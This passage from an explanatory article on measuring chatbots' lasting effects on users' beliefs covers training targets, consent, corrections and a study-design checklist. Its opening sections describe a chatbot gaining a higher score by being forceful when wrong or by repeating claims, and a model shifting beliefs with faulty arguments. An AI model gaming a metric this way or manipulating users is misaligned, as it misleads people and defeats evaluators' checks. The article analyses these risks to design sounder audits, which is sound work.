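Using retained belief as a training target would reward chatbots for being forceful. Suppose two chatbots are each right in 90% of their claims. The forceful one moves users 20 points towards its claims, whether or not they are true. The careful one moves users 17 points when it is right and only two when it is wrong, because it admits that it is unsure.

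Forceful: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16.0 points towards the truth

Careful: 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 2 = 15.1 points towards the truth

The forceful chatbot scores higher, although its mistakes mislead people ten times as much. Reporting separate results for the claims it got wrong would reveal this. A chatbot could also raise its score by repeating itself. One extra repetition makes little difference after a month, but an assistant that people use every day could repeat a claim every week.

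Asking people for their reasons helps to detect both shortcuts. Ines can probably answer the question about pasta too if she says that reheating does not make old rice safe, because a toxin survives the heat, but probably not if she remembers only that the chatbot was very insistent. Researchers can also ask how sure people are, to check their calibration. They can end the follow-up by showing people good new evidence to see whether they change their minds, since someone whom a chatbot has informed well should be able to revise a belief as well as defend it.

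Retained belief is still not a safe target, because developers could also train for the extra questions. Hewitt and colleagues say that their own benchmark should not be used as a target, and Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model could move people's beliefs in the right direction with faulty arguments. Delayed tests are safer as an audit, with questions the developer has not seen and a separate check of the transcripts for manipulation.

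Someone has to decide what is true before a delayed test can measure whether users' beliefs are accurate. An answer key works for many claims about medicines or food, but on disputed policies, its writer could favour one side. Comparing AI with deliberative polls avoids naming a correct opinion but still involves judgment, because experts choose what participants read. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. A developer could reasonably limit delayed tests to settled facts at first.

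**Averages can hide differences between users.** A gain of six percentage points could mean that 6% of users learned the right answer and nobody switched from right to wrong, or that 10% learned it and 4% switched from right to wrong. Evaluators should report both kinds of switch in each group, since some people in the comparison group will change their answers too. They should also look at different populations. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an average across countries would have described none of them well.

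### Consent, stored conversations and corrections

People who know that a memory test is coming may study for it. Researchers can avoid this by telling participants to expect more questions in two months without revealing the questions. Consent given on the first day may not be enough for a long study. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people review and change their choices as a study goes on. For instance, a participant might agree to answer more questions but ask the researchers to delete the conversation.

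A follow-up study has to keep contact details for months, and people tell chatbots things they would not write in a survey. Researchers should store the contact details apart from the transcripts and set a date for deleting both. They can often delete a transcript sooner, once they have recorded which claims came up and what the chatbot said about them.

False claims create a conflict between protecting participants and measuring what they retain. Shen and colleagues told participants about the hidden aim at the end of the session. Akbulut and colleagues explained it in a video and in writing, then quizzed participants to check that they understood. Both were right to do so, although it prevented anyone from measuring how long the manipulation would have lasted. Trattner's protocol gives the correct answers only after the delayed test. This delay is acceptable for a harmless claim about a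 sports drink, but not if a chatbot has told someone that reheating makes old rice safe.

In a study of ordinary chatbots, researchers should check the transcripts on the same day and correct any dangerous claim immediately. They should then drop that claim from the main analysis for every group. Dropping only the people they corrected would remove those the chatbot had misled, making the chatbot look better. Researchers should repeat the correction at the follow-up, since people often forget corrections within a month. They can still measure how long the correction lasted, and use harmless claims to study how long false beliefs last.

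### A checklist for claims of lasting benefit or harm

- **Comparison:** Did a computer assign people to the groups at random, and what did the comparison group do?
- **Delay and access:** How long after the conversation did people answer, and what could they look up? "Lasting" should refer to the longest delay tested.
- **Early tests:** Did some people answer only at the follow-up, so that an earlier test could not help them remember?
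- **Persistence:** Does the report give the difference between the groups at both times, with margins of error, and not just the change within the chatbot group?
- **Dropout:** How many people returned in each group, and does the result survive cautious assumptions about the rest?
- **Questions:** Can the answers separate a false belief from a guess? Did the test include claims that the chatbot got wrong?
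- **Answer key:** Who wrote it, when, and from what evidence?
- **Claims of benefit:** Could people explain their answers or apply them to a related case? How many switched from a right answer to a wrong one?
- **Claims of harm:** Did people get worse, or did they only improve less than another group? Trattner warns that doing worse than people who practised without AI does not show that anyone lost a skill.
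- **Claims of no effect:** Was the study large enough to rule out an effect that would matter?
- **Early measures:** If the researchers predicted the lasting effect, which delayed tests show that such predictions work?
- **Relevance:** Which model version did people use, and does the current product share the feature that mattered? Did they raise the subject themselves, or did researchers pay them to discuss it?
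- **Planning:** Did the researchers register the main follow-up analysis before they saw the data?
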